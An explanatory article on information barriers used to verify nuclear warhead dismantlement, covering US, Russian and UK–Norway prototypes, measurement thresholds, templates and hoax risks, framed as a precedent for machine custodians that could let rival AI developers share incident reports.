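# Information barriers in nuclear warhead verification as a precedent for machine custodians of secrets between rivals

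## What is an information barrier, and why does inspecting a warhead call for one?

An information barrier is a system of electronics, software and procedures that measures a secret object and shows an observer only a kind of answer agreed in advance, usually a green or red light. Since the 1990s, weapons laboratories in several countries, including the United States, Russia, Britain and China, have built such systems so that one state could check another's nuclear warheads without learning how they work. No arms control agreement has yet used one to confirm that a warhead was genuine before its owner took it apart.

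Two parties use the machine. The host owns the secret object and lets it be checked, and the inspector wants to know whether the host's declaration about it is true. In warhead verification, both are normally states, or teams of officials and scientists acting for them. The host declares that a container holds a nuclear warhead that is about to be dismantled.

An information barrier is one kind of machine custodian, a device or program that replaces a trusted person by receiving secrets from rivals and releasing only the answers they agreed on. Competing AI companies or states might want a machine custodian for their reports of AI incidents. Each would like to know whether the others have met the same failure, and whether a rival's account of its own record is true. Each also has reason to withhold the full report, which may describe an unrepaired weakness or a training method worth copying.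 The host and inspector of a warhead face a similar problem, and weapons laboratories have spent more than thirty years trying to build a machine to solve it.

### What the inspector fears and what the host fears

Dismantling a warhead, as the US Department of Energy uses the term, means separating its high explosives from its fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction. An inspector who sees a closed container enter a dismantlement plant, and later sees explosives and fissile material leave separately, still can't be sure the container held a real warhead. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) describes how the host could dismantle a mock object, or hoax, and keep the actual warhead at a secret location. If the inspector's own state is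 scrapping real weapons in return, it would be giving them up while the host keeps its own.

Opening the container would show whether it holds a real warhead, but the host will not allow it because weapon designs are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this secrecy: design information could help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon sooner, and an adversary able to model the host's warheads accurately could weaken the host's confidence in its own deterrent.

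The United States measured how hard these two fears pull against each other as early as 1967. In an exercise called Field Test 34, American inspectors followed the destruction of 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through four plants, working at four levels of access. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, reproduce the results from the declassified final report:

| Access level | Classified items exposed | Correct calls on whether a weapon was real |
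|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 34 | 48% |
| 2 | 41 | 68% |
| 3 | 60 | 75% |
| 4 (highest) | 112 | 80% |

At the lowest level the inspectors were mostly guessing, yet 34 classified items were still exposed. Between the third and fourth levels, the number of exposed items nearly doubled, while the inspectors made five more correct calls in a hundred. The plants had not tried to hide anything, so a careful host would have lost fewer secrets. The final report judged that a purpose-built plant with tight restrictions could protect almost all the classified items, but it expected inspectors there to have very low confidence.

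### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

The host also has a legal reason for caution. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and treats every other member as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or in any way to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them. Article II forbids the non-nuclear states to receive the weapons or seek help in making them.

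Neither article mentions what an inspector may see. The limit comes from how governments interpret the text, and their interpretations differ. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British Ministry of Defence's research, says the common reading is that anyone who learns about a weapon's design during an inspection must not pass the knowledge on. Britain and some other states take the stricter view that the inspection must not reveal such knowledge to the inspector at all.

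The stricter reading comes close to requiring an information barrier whenever the inspector comes from a non-nuclear state, as in the joint research that Britain and Norway began in 2007. Two nuclear-weapon states inspecting each other, such as Russia and the United States, are in a different legal position, because the ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers and both already have the weapons. For them the obstacle is national secrecy, since each has strong military reasons not to show the other its warheads even if doing so would break no treaty.

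### What radiation gave away on the Black Sea

A detector outside a closed casing can pick up information worth hiding, because uranium and plutonium are radioactive. Each of their isotopes (forms of an element that differ in the weight of the nucleus) emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that sorts gamma rays finely by energy produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks a physicist can assign to particular isotopes. The heights of the peaks give further information, because they depend on how much of each isotope is present and what the rays passed through on their way out.

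On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Union let a group of American scientists record such a spectrum from a live warhead on a cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Soviet government wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the US government, which was ahead in deploying them, replied that nobody could verify such limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental organisation, assembled the American team. The US government opposed the trip because its navy feared having to admit Soviet inspectors to American ships. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) note in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* that neither government had previously knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma detector close to one of its warheads.

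The physicists set the detector on the launcher, directly above the warhead, and let it count for some minutes. They used no information barrier and kept the whole spectrum. It showed clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the two fissile isotopes they were looking for. It also showed uranium-232, an artificial isotope, and Fetter and von Hippel inferred from this that the Soviet Union was recycling uranium from its production reactors into weapons. One short reading through a closed launcher had revealed to foreign scientists something about the Soviet weapons industry that had no bearing on whether a warhead was present.

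Experts disagree about whether the measurements taught the American team anything dangerous. Fetter and von Hippel concluded that they revealed no sensitive design information. The team's leader, Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, also found no design details of military significance, but he thought that a series of readings taken a few centimetres apart might have revealed something of the weapon's internal layout. Fichtlscherer and colleagues (2026) think the episode revealed more, and that the publications that followed it are probably the most precise public knowledge of how a real nuclear weapon is built. They are referring partly to theoretical warhead models, and physicists were already calculating with models of that kind in 1988, so their remark does not prove that the detector recorded a design. Still, the spectrum surprised the American team in two respects,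 and specialists learn something about an object when a measurement corrects what they had calculated from open literature. The visitors also gave their reassurance after they had the data, but a host needs it before the detector is switched on.

The full spectrum also did not settle whether the object was a warhead. Anderson and colleagues mention that people have sometimes suggested the fissile material on the *Slava* was not one. The peaks prove that uranium and plutonium were present, but a hoax object made from the same metals would produce the same peaks.

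Cochran concluded that an analyser could record only whether certain agreed spectral lines were present and reveal nothing about the others. This is the basic idea of an information barrier, and it would protect the design without making fissile material any harder to detect.

### What treaties counted instead

Governments did not take up the suggestion at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union left sea-launched cruise missiles out of their main treaty and in 1990 settled for a declared ceiling of 880 on the long-range nuclear versions, with annual statements of planned deployments. According to Cliff and colleagues, the experiment had no follow-up.

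As *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes, the treaties the two powers signed limited the vehicles that carry warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and provided for on-site inspections and monitoring at factory perimeters, but not for checking a warhead's identity. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) counted warheads by their association with missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and its inspectors also visited missiles and bombers. Missiles and bombers are large, and satellites can follow many of their movements, but warheads are small and easy to move, and what is inside them is secret.

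These treaties did allow radiation detectors for one purpose, which was to confirm that an object was not nuclear. New START inspectors could hold a neutron detector to an object that the host had declared non-nuclear, such as something mounted on a missile beside its warheads. Weapon plutonium constantly emits neutrons, and at the Black Sea a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the *Slava*'s warhead at distances of up to 76 metres. A close-range reading no higher than the natural background therefore supports the host's declaration. It also reveals no secrets, because an object without nuclear material has no nuclear design to expose. Confirming that an object is a warhead is more difficult, because the inspector's instrument has to measure the emissions that the host wants to protect.

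Counting delivery vehicles worked fairly well for deployed long-range weapons, but it did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Perry cites a US government estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 Russian short-range warheads. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, argue that a future treaty might well limit all warheads, deployed or not, and that inspectors would then have to examine individual weapons.

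No such treaty is in sight. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States did not answer Russia's offer to keep observing its central limits informally, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States wants China included in any new agreement. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) attributes China's reluctance to its smaller stockpile, a little over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. No state has ever confirmed, under an arms control agreement, that another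 state dismantled a warhead, so everything known about information barriers comes from laboratories, demonstrations and exercises.

### What the machine has to do

An information barrier lets the detector collect the secret data but keeps it inside the equipment. The inspector no longer has to see into the warhead, but both sides must trust the machine, and they distrust it for opposite reasons. The host worries that the data will leak, perhaps through a side channel (an unplanned path such as stray electrical signals). The inspector worries that a hidden switch will turn the light green for a fake warhead. Yan and Glaser call these concerns serious obstacles to adopting such systems.

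Certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe to bring near a warhead and leaks no secrets, and authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment gives correct results and that nobody has altered it. Many writers, including Yan and Glaser, also speak of "authenticating" the warhead, but calling that step "confirmation" is less confusing.

The equipment inside the barrier can check an object in either of two ways. It can test for attributes, which are yes-or-no properties such as "plutonium mass above the agreed threshold". The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, pursued this method in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The equipment can instead compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a reference item that both sides already accept as a genuine warhead or component,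 and report whether the two match. The inspector's confidence in the reference item, which some physicists call a "golden copy", has to come from circumstances, such as its removal from a missile that the inspector picked at random.

Neither kind of answer helps if somebody can swap the object after it passes the test. So inspectors also need a chain of custody, which is unbroken evidence from seals, cameras and observation that the item tested is the one that reached the dismantlement bench. A 1997 US Department of Energy study found it very hard to tell whether an object arriving at a plant was a real warhead, so it suggested starting the chain much earlier, perhaps at the base where the weapon was deployed.

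Kowitt and colleagues give three tests for any scheme of this sort. It must accept genuine items (specificity), reject hoaxes (sensitivity), and give the inspector no sensitive information (privacy). Strictly, the inspector should learn only the agreed answer. Any two of the tests are easy to pass together. A box that always shows a green light accepts every genuine warhead and leaks nothing, and a box that always shows red rejects every hoax and also leaks nothing. Handing over complete measurements and drawings would do well on the first two tests but fail the third. Because radioactive decay is random, two measurements of the same object never agree exactly, so even a machine that works properly will sometimes reject a real warhead or accept a good imitation. The host and the inspector have to agree in advance how often it may make each error.

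## How does a secret measurement become a pass or a fail?

The best-documented information barriers test for attributes of plutonium, and they share one basic design. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) describes it for a machine meant for Mayak, a Russian site where the United States was helping to build a store for plutonium from dismantled weapons. An operator puts a closed container into a measuring chamber. Two detectors record its radiation, and a small computer attached to each, called an analyser, calculates physical quantities from the readings. A third unit compares those quantities with thresholds that both sides have agreed, and switches on a green or red light for each attribute. All data produced before the comparison are secret. The whole measurement may take no more than an hour.

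### What the two detectors contribute

One detector is a gamma spectrometer, the kind of instrument that the American physicists took aboard the *Slava*. Its sensor is a crystal of very pure germanium, cooled to about −170 °C. A gamma ray absorbed in the crystal releases a pulse of electric charge proportional to its energy, and the electronics sort the pulses by size into a spectrum. The Mayak design analyses only gamma-ray energies between 630 and 670 keV (thousand electronvolts). Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 both have peaks in this band, so the analyser can find their ratio and little else. Rays of this energy also get through thick containers. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) reports that 0.3 millimetres of lead stops half the gamma rays at 150 keV, but stopping half at 600 keV takes 5.2 millimetres. The device that Britain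 and Norway later built uses the same band.

The analyser reports that plutonium is present if its peaks at 646.0 and 658.9 keV rise at least five standard deviations above the level around them (a standard deviation is the typical size of the random error). It finds the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 by comparing the areas of their peaks at 642.5 and 646.0 keV. Weapon plutonium contains little plutonium-240, and the United States and Russia agreed to accept any ratio below 0.1 as weapons quality. Plutonium from power reactors has a ratio of about 0.25. Johnson (2000) explains in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* that a neutral figure was necessary because Russia keeps its own definition of weapons-grade plutonium secret.

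The other detector, a neutron multiplicity counter, is there mainly to find the mass. It consists of 60 to 130 gas-filled tubes arranged around the container. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and each split releases several neutrons at once. Neutrons also emerge one at a time when alpha particles from the plutonium hit light elements such as oxygen. The counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes, and from these three rates the analyser solves for three unknowns:

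- *F*, the number of spontaneous fissions per second
- *M*, the multiplication, which grows as the first neutrons cause further fissions
- *α*, the ratio of neutrons from light elements to neutrons from spontaneous fission

The equations use known nuclear constants and the counter's efficiency, so engineers don't have to calibrate the counter on a copy of the secret item, which the inspector couldn't check.

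A gram of plutonium-240 undergoes 473.5 spontaneous fissions a second, so *F* gives the mass of that isotope. The ratio *R* from the gamma spectrometer then gives the total:

total plutonium ≈ (*F* ÷ 473.5) × (1 + 1/*R*)

A hypothetical item with 60,000 fissions a second and a ratio of 0.065 would contain about 127 grams of plutonium-240 and, ignoring the rarer isotopes, about 2,080 grams of plutonium in total. It would pass a threshold of 2 kilograms.

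The formula needs an accurate ratio, which is hard to measure because plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays. Göttsche and Kirchner calculate that 2.4 millimetres of plutonium stops half of the gamma rays at 600 keV, so the spectrometer mostly measures the surface of a solid piece. They warn that the method works only if the isotopic mix is the same throughout. A hoax object with a reactor-grade core under several millimetres of weapons-grade metal would give too low a ratio, and the formula would overstate its mass because the core emits more neutrons per gram than that ratio implies.

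### How the barrier holds the data

MacArthur writes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the best way to protect data is never to acquire them, and measuring only a narrow energy band follows that rule. The data the machine must collect stay inside shielded cabinets and cables, which block stray electrical signals. A simple one-way circuit, the output data barrier, connects the machine to the lights. It contains no software and limits what can pass.

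The design also leaves no secrets behind when the power is off. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) specifies computers without hard drives. The programs sit on read-only chips, and the measurements stay in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. A separate circuit called the security watchdog, built in the Mayak design from simple relays without software, controls the power. It cuts the power if somebody opens a door, disturbs a tamper sensor or inserts a secret item incorrectly, and it gives no sign of which of these happened.

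An inspector who saw only lights would have no way to test the machine, so it has two modes. In open mode, the doors may be open and screens may show the full data, but the machine will run this way only with non-secret test sources in specially shaped containers. Sensors in the chamber treat every other container as secret. In secure mode, the doors are shut, the screens are disconnected and only the lights work. The watchdog connects to the measuring electronics only through the power line, so the analysers receive no signal indicating the mode. Langner and colleagues argue that this assures the inspector that the equipment behaves the same way in both modes. It rules out a cheating program that depends on the mode signal, but not one that reacts to the radiation of a particular test source.

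Secrecy also made the machines hard to repair. Two early American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, but that would add another opening in the barrier and another part for the inspector to worry about.

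### The Trilateral Initiative and the AVNG

Langner and colleagues were describing the AVNG, an attribute verification system that came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia had suggested. The initiative aimed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor weapon material that Russia and the United States no longer needed, and to make sure it never went back into weapons.

In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recounts how the parties decided what to attempt. They could have limited the project to non-secret material, which would have needed no new method. They could also have tried to confirm that items were warheads or particular components, but that raised much greater security concerns and required templates that the agency could trust. They chose to accept secret items without trying to establish that these were warheads.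 The machine therefore showed three green lights if plutonium was present, the isotopic ratio was below 0.1, and the mass was above a threshold set for each site.

American experts showed a first prototype at Los Alamos, one of the US weapons laboratories, in June 1999. By November 2001, in Shea's account, the two governments were close to agreeing on a model legal text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project. In 2002 they declared the work complete. They also announced that their experts would discuss further three-way cooperation, but Mayhew (2021) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that no such meeting took place.

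Accounts differ on how close the project came to a working system. The joint working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification. Mayhew lists equipment checks among the unsettled matters, along with costs and the conditions under which material could leave monitoring. His account fits the dates better, because the AVNG did not exist until seven years later.

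Russian and American weapons scientists continued without the IAEA. The Russian nuclear centre at Sarov built the AVNG with American money. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, record that the Russian design relied more on software than American ones did and put the detectors in a shielded room instead of shielded boxes. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, regards the project as proof that adversaries can design such a machine together. He thinks it took much too long, and blames staff turnover, budgets and policy makers. The two teams had a narrow task because they had agreed on the three attributes and the need for a barrier before they started. Luke doubts that the Americans would otherwise have been allowed to discuss what needed protecting.

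The finished machine ran for a joint audience over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the machine stood in a secure area that the American observers did not enter. The observers sat in a conference room, followed events by telephone and watched the day's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to wave at the camera.

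The machine showed the correct lights for every source. It also shut down as designed when the operators opened the electronics room in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power. But the sources were all test objects, and the only one the Russians measured in secure mode was a kilogram of plutonium with a reactor-like ratio, which should fail on both ratio and mass.

### The 2000 demonstration on a real weapon component

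An information barrier had already measured a real weapon component nine years earlier, at Los Alamos. Avens, Doyle and Mullen (2001), in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, explain why the Americans went to the trouble. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium entering the Mayak store came from dismantled weapons, but Russia treated its isotopic composition and mass as secret. So the United States took the part of the host and tried the method on one of its own secrets. On 16 August 2000 a Russian delegation watched the machine test a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, for six attributes:

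| Attribute | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Several characteristic gamma peaks stand clearly above the background |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Last chemical purification before 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | Neutron and gamma signs of oxide do not both appear |
| Symmetry | No bank of neutron tubes differs from the average of all eight by more than 15% |

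The date in the age test comes from a Russian-American agreement that kept plutonium produced since the start of 1997 out of weapons. The oxide test is indirect because, as Johnson explains, no radiation measurement directly proves that plutonium of unknown shape is metal. He gives four requirements for a useful attribute. It should help separate acceptable items from others, a machine should be able to measure it in a practical time, negotiators should be able to discuss it without revealing a secret, and measuring it should reveal as little else as possible. The designers had also wanted to test for gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal, but dropped the idea when their detectors could not find it reliably even in samples known to contain it.

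The operators began the demonstration by starting the machine and measuring the natural background. In open mode, the Americans then measured two non-secret objects, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with a high share of plutonium-240 and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The visitors could compare the full data with the lights. The operators next switched to secure mode and put in the pit, which passed all six tests. The Russians then chose one of the two earlier objects, the oxide, to be measured again in secure mode, to check that the lights matched the first result. Finally, the operators showed that the watchdog shut the machine down when somebody tried to breach the barrier, and the visitors examined the equipment up close.

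This is good evidence that a host can protect a real weapon component to its own satisfaction, because the American authorities certified the machine for the purpose. There is less evidence that the machine can satisfy an inspector. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, says that the designers documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it. Archer, in *Third Generation Attribute Measurement System*, acknowledges that nobody had truly exercised authentication on any of the earlier American machines.

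### What the later American machines changed

American laboratories built the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (NG-AMS) between 2005 and 2008, using off-the-shelf parts to gain trust. Neither side would have made the parts, and an inspector could buy identical ones without saying what they were for. White judged that this made the machine easier to build but harder to authenticate. The 2000 system had started from programs small enough for a floppy disk. The new one ran a version of Microsoft Windows from a disc of about 400 megabytes, and a script imitated a person at the keyboard and mouse. An inspector would have had to trust all of that code because it was inside the barrier. The designers did simplify one part, replacing the computer that makes the threshold comparison with a single basic chip.

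Archer's paper describes the plan for a third-generation system, 3G-AMS. It was to measure uranium and high explosives as well as plutonium, in whole weapons or their components, and to involve certification and authentication teams from the start. Uranium is harder to test than plutonium because, as Göttsche and Kirchner note, even a little shielding spoils its gamma spectrum. An inspector may therefore have to send neutrons into the object and count what comes out. That method may need calibration on objects similar to the secret one, a step the plutonium systems had avoided.

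### When the true value lies near a threshold

A threshold turns a measurement with random error into an answer that appears certain. How often the answer is wrong depends on how far the object's true value is from the threshold. Apart from the threshold of 0.100, the numbers in this example are invented.

Item A has a true isotopic ratio of 0.095 and should pass. Item B has a true ratio of 0.107 and should fail. The machine's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, so A lies one standard deviation below the threshold and B lies 1.4 above it. On a bell curve, 16% of readings are more than one standard deviation too high, and 8% are more than 1.4 too low. A therefore fails 16 times in a hundred, and B passes 8 times in a hundred. The two sides could try to improve on this in several ways:

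| Rule | A wrongly fails | B wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement, threshold at 0.100 | 16% | 8% |
| Threshold moved to 0.105 | 2% | 34% |
| Second attempt allowed after a red light | 3% | 16% |
| Four times the counting time | 2% | 0.3% |

Loosening the threshold or allowing a second attempt makes both an honest host and a cheating one more likely to pass. Only longer counting reduces both wrongful failures and wrongful passes. Counting four times as many gamma rays halves the random error, but it would take the machine well past its one-hour limit.

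The simplest remedy is to set the threshold far from the value of any genuine item. Johnson accepted that the 2000 machine's ratio might be off by about 10%, but thought this hardly mattered because American weapons plutonium is so far below the threshold of 0.1. A typical American sample has a ratio of 0.064, which is more than seven of the example's standard deviations below the threshold. The Mayak specification requires the expected material to pass by at least three standard deviations, which would limit false fails to about one in a thousand for each threshold.

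The makers of the AVNG did prepare a source that would be hard for the machine to classify. According to Livke, Hauck and colleagues, in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, one of its four plutonium sources has a certified ratio of 0.107 and contains 2,006 grams of plutonium, only 6 grams above the mass threshold. A 1% error in the mass would be 20 grams. Slides with the same title (Livke, Bulatov and colleagues, 2010) report that the neutron counters used to check the sources differed from the certified masses by 0.6% to 4.5%. A sound machine could therefore easily have shown a red light for the mass of that source. *Testing the AVNG* (2010) mentions trials of the thresholds before the demonstration, but the measurements that Kondratov and colleagues list for the American observers involve only the three easier sources.

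### Comparing an item with a template

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built one portable device for each method. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes both. TRADS, finished in 1999, tests complete weapons for plutonium attributes with a single germanium detector and no neutron counter. Because plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays, TRADS can establish only a minimum mass, and Seager concedes that the threshold may have to be well below the true mass.

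TRIS, which followed in 2000 and 2001, uses templates. Its sodium iodide detector separates energies much less finely than a germanium detector. The operator first measures a reference item, and the counts in broad energy bands form the template. Each band has an allowance for differences between genuine items. The allowance is 1% for several bands dominated by plutonium-239 or uranium-235, 20% for a band affected by americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, and 30% for one that depends on uranium-232. The device leaves out two bands, one because its isotope varies too much and the other because small calibration errors would distort its count.

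A common way to compare two such sets of counts is to divide each difference by its allowance, square the result and add up the squares. A 2% difference adds 4 to the total in a band with a 1% allowance, but only 0.01 in a band with a 20% allowance. If the total stays below an agreed limit, the items match. This limit is still a threshold, with the same trade-off between false passes and false fails. But the two sides only have to agree on how much difference to tolerate, and the host never has to declare a mass or an isotopic ratio.

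Inside TRIS, one processor handles the secret spectrum and another handles the keypad and the messages. They communicate by light, and a welded steel case encloses them. An inspector can scan the welds with eddy currents (small currents that a magnetic coil creates in the metal) and compare the result with an earlier scan. Sandia drilled holes as small as 1.6 millimetres in a test case and plugged or welded them, and the scans revealed damage that the eye could not see.

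One of the two cryptographic checks on the device's contents is a keyed hash, which protects its programs. A hash is a short number computed from a file so that almost any change to the file changes the number. The inspector enters a key, the device computes a hash from the key and its own programs, and the inspector compares the result with the hash from an identical processor whose programs are known to be correct. The inspector uses a new key each time so that a device that has been tampered with cannot replay an old answer.

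The template carries a digital signature. Host and inspector each supply a random number, and the device combines the two to create a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The device signs the template when recording it and checks the signature before every later comparison. As long as nobody can extract the private key, neither side can swap the template unnoticed. But the signature does not hide the template's contents, so the host has to guard the template for as long as it remains in use.

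TRIS grew out of an older Sandia device, the Radiation Identification System. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, ranks that device and Oak Ridge's Nuclear Materials Identification System as the most mature template systems of their time. It also describes CIVET, a Brookhaven laboratory system that uses high-resolution gamma measurements.

### The initialization problem

A template system needs a genuine warhead or component to start from, and specialists call the difficulty of getting one the initialization problem. Langner and colleagues explain that inspectors normally test their instruments on reference materials they have checked independently, and that the best source of these is the stock they are about to inspect. When that stock is secret, an independent check would reveal the secrets. Non-secret test sources are enough for an attribute system but not for a template system.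 If the reference item is a fake, the machine will show green for every fake of the same kind and red for every genuine warhead.

The usual proposal is to take the reference item from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random. A state that relies on its weapons for deterrence has a strong reason to keep real ones on its missiles, and it can't predict which missile the inspector will choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host has put fakes in one in ten of its deployed warhead positions, and the inspector picks three. The chance that all three are fakes is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance of a mixture is 27%, and the mismatch would then reveal the fraud. To have a good chance of passing off a fake as the reference item, the host would have to disarm a large part of its force.

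The argument is strong for warheads on missiles and weaker for others. A warhead in storage deters nobody today, so a host loses little by keeping fakes there. Each type of warhead needs its own reference item, and a type that is no longer deployed has no missiles to choose from. The chain of custody also has to begin at the missile, as soon as the inspector has chosen. Later designs compare two objects directly instead of storing a template, but they still need one object that everybody accepts as genuine.

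### What it would take to fool each system

Making an object that passes an attribute test can be easy for a state with spare plutonium, as the AVNG's own test sources show. Livke and colleagues report that the Mayak plant made all four sources from plutonium oxide powder extracted from spent reactor fuel. One of them, a steel can containing 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, got three green lights in the 2009 demonstration. The machine was working correctly, because the lights indicate properties of the plutonium, not whether the object is a warhead. The six tests of the 2000 demonstration should reject the powder because it is oxide, but a plain, symmetrical lump of old weapons-grade metal weighing more than 500 grams would pass them all.

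The host gives up real weapons plutonium in such a hoax, at least if inspectors keep the object under watch afterwards. That is enough for an agreement that limits plutonium, but it may not be enough for one that counts warheads. Shea mentions that Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, enough to make about 17,000 objects that meet a 2-kilogram threshold. A host with that much to spare could hand over surplus plutonium and keep its warheads.

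Tighter thresholds would make hoaxes harder, and Göttsche and Kirchner warn that an attribute test becomes pointless when the thresholds are too far from the real values. But a threshold close to the real mass gives the inspector a good estimate of it. Repeated tests at different thresholds would reveal even more. If each answer halves the range of possible values, ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The two sides therefore have to set the thresholds before the first measurement and keep them fixed.

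A template is harder to fool than an attribute test, because a fake has to reproduce the genuine item's radiation across many energy bands, to within about 1% in some of them. But the host has to keep a secret measurement for years, whereas an attribute machine holds no secret once it is off. The inspector also has to trust that the reference item is genuine. Running an attribute test on that item before recording the template would expose a fake without weapons-grade plutonium, but not one that contained enough of it.

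## What happened when Britain, Norway and others tried out inspections?

In 2007 Britain and Norway set up the UK–Norway Initiative, the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to work together on warhead verification. They began to practise following an object through a plant and writing a report on whether the host's declaration was true. Foreign visitors to the demonstrations of 2000 and 2009 watched a machine measure plutonium, but did not have to do either of these tasks.

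Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the first three years of their joint project in a working paper for a review conference of the NPT. The project grew out of talks in late 2006 between the British Ministry of Defence, Norway's radiation protection authority and VERTIC, the non-governmental organisation that published the report by Cliff and colleagues. VERTIC stayed on as an independent observer. Four Norwegian laboratories worked with the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and maintains Britain's warheads. The Norwegians wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could add to confidence in a nuclear power's disarmament.

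The partners worked on an information barrier and on "managed access", the rules and precautions under which a host lets outsiders into a secret site.

### Torland's last ten bombs

The planners invented two countries and a treaty between them. Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" gravity bombs. It invited Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to follow one bomb through dismantlement. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. Reversing their real roles let each side see the problem from the other's position. It also lowered the risk of a leak, because the Norwegian hosts had no real weapon secrets to reveal. The joint team designed the mock weapons plant, which stood in Norway, from simple elements that any country's weapons complex might contain.

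The radioactive part of the "bomb" was cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. The UK government explained in an outline of its verification programme that this substitute let both teams discuss every technical problem freely. It also made the measurement easier, because cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, while plutonium emits many weaker ones at energies close together.

AWE built a prototype information barrier in Britain, and two of the laboratories built another in Norway from the same joint design. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made of ordinary commercial parts. The unit compared the recorded gamma energies with those of the declared material, showed a green or red light, and immediately deleted the data. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any of the unit's electronic modules and could then check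 the one removed. After the measurement, the inspector could in principle examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

### Following one weapon through the plant

The British inspectors made a familiarisation visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement, which took several days. They handed over phones and watches, and wrote on numbered notepads that the host collected and reviewed. They could not watch the weapon being dismantled, so they tried to control everything that entered or left the dismantlement area.

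First they used gamma and neutron monitors to sweep the area for hidden radioactive material, and put seals on the inside of the building. After each stage of the work, the information barrier checked the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core. Detectors without a barrier checked that all the other containers held nothing radioactive. If both results were right, the core could not have left in a container declared empty.

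The host supplied the seals, so it might have been able to swap them unnoticed. The inspectors therefore mixed glitter into an adhesive and added some to each seal, giving each one a random pattern. They photographed the patterns and later compared old and new photographs by flicking between them on their own computers, in an office outside the high-security area.

The inspectors used the information barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets.

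That confidence had a weak basis. The host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements. A photograph in Mykkeltveit (2012), *Semiannual Technical Summary*, shows a host technician operating the information barrier while an inspector looks on. The players assumed that certification and authentication had already taken place, so the exercise tested whether such a device fits into an inspection, but not whether an inspector would have good reason to trust its indicator light. All four measurements were also of the object the device had been programmed to find. The inspectors cited the host's "exemplary" cooperation as one reason for their confidence, but a cheating host would also try to seem helpful.

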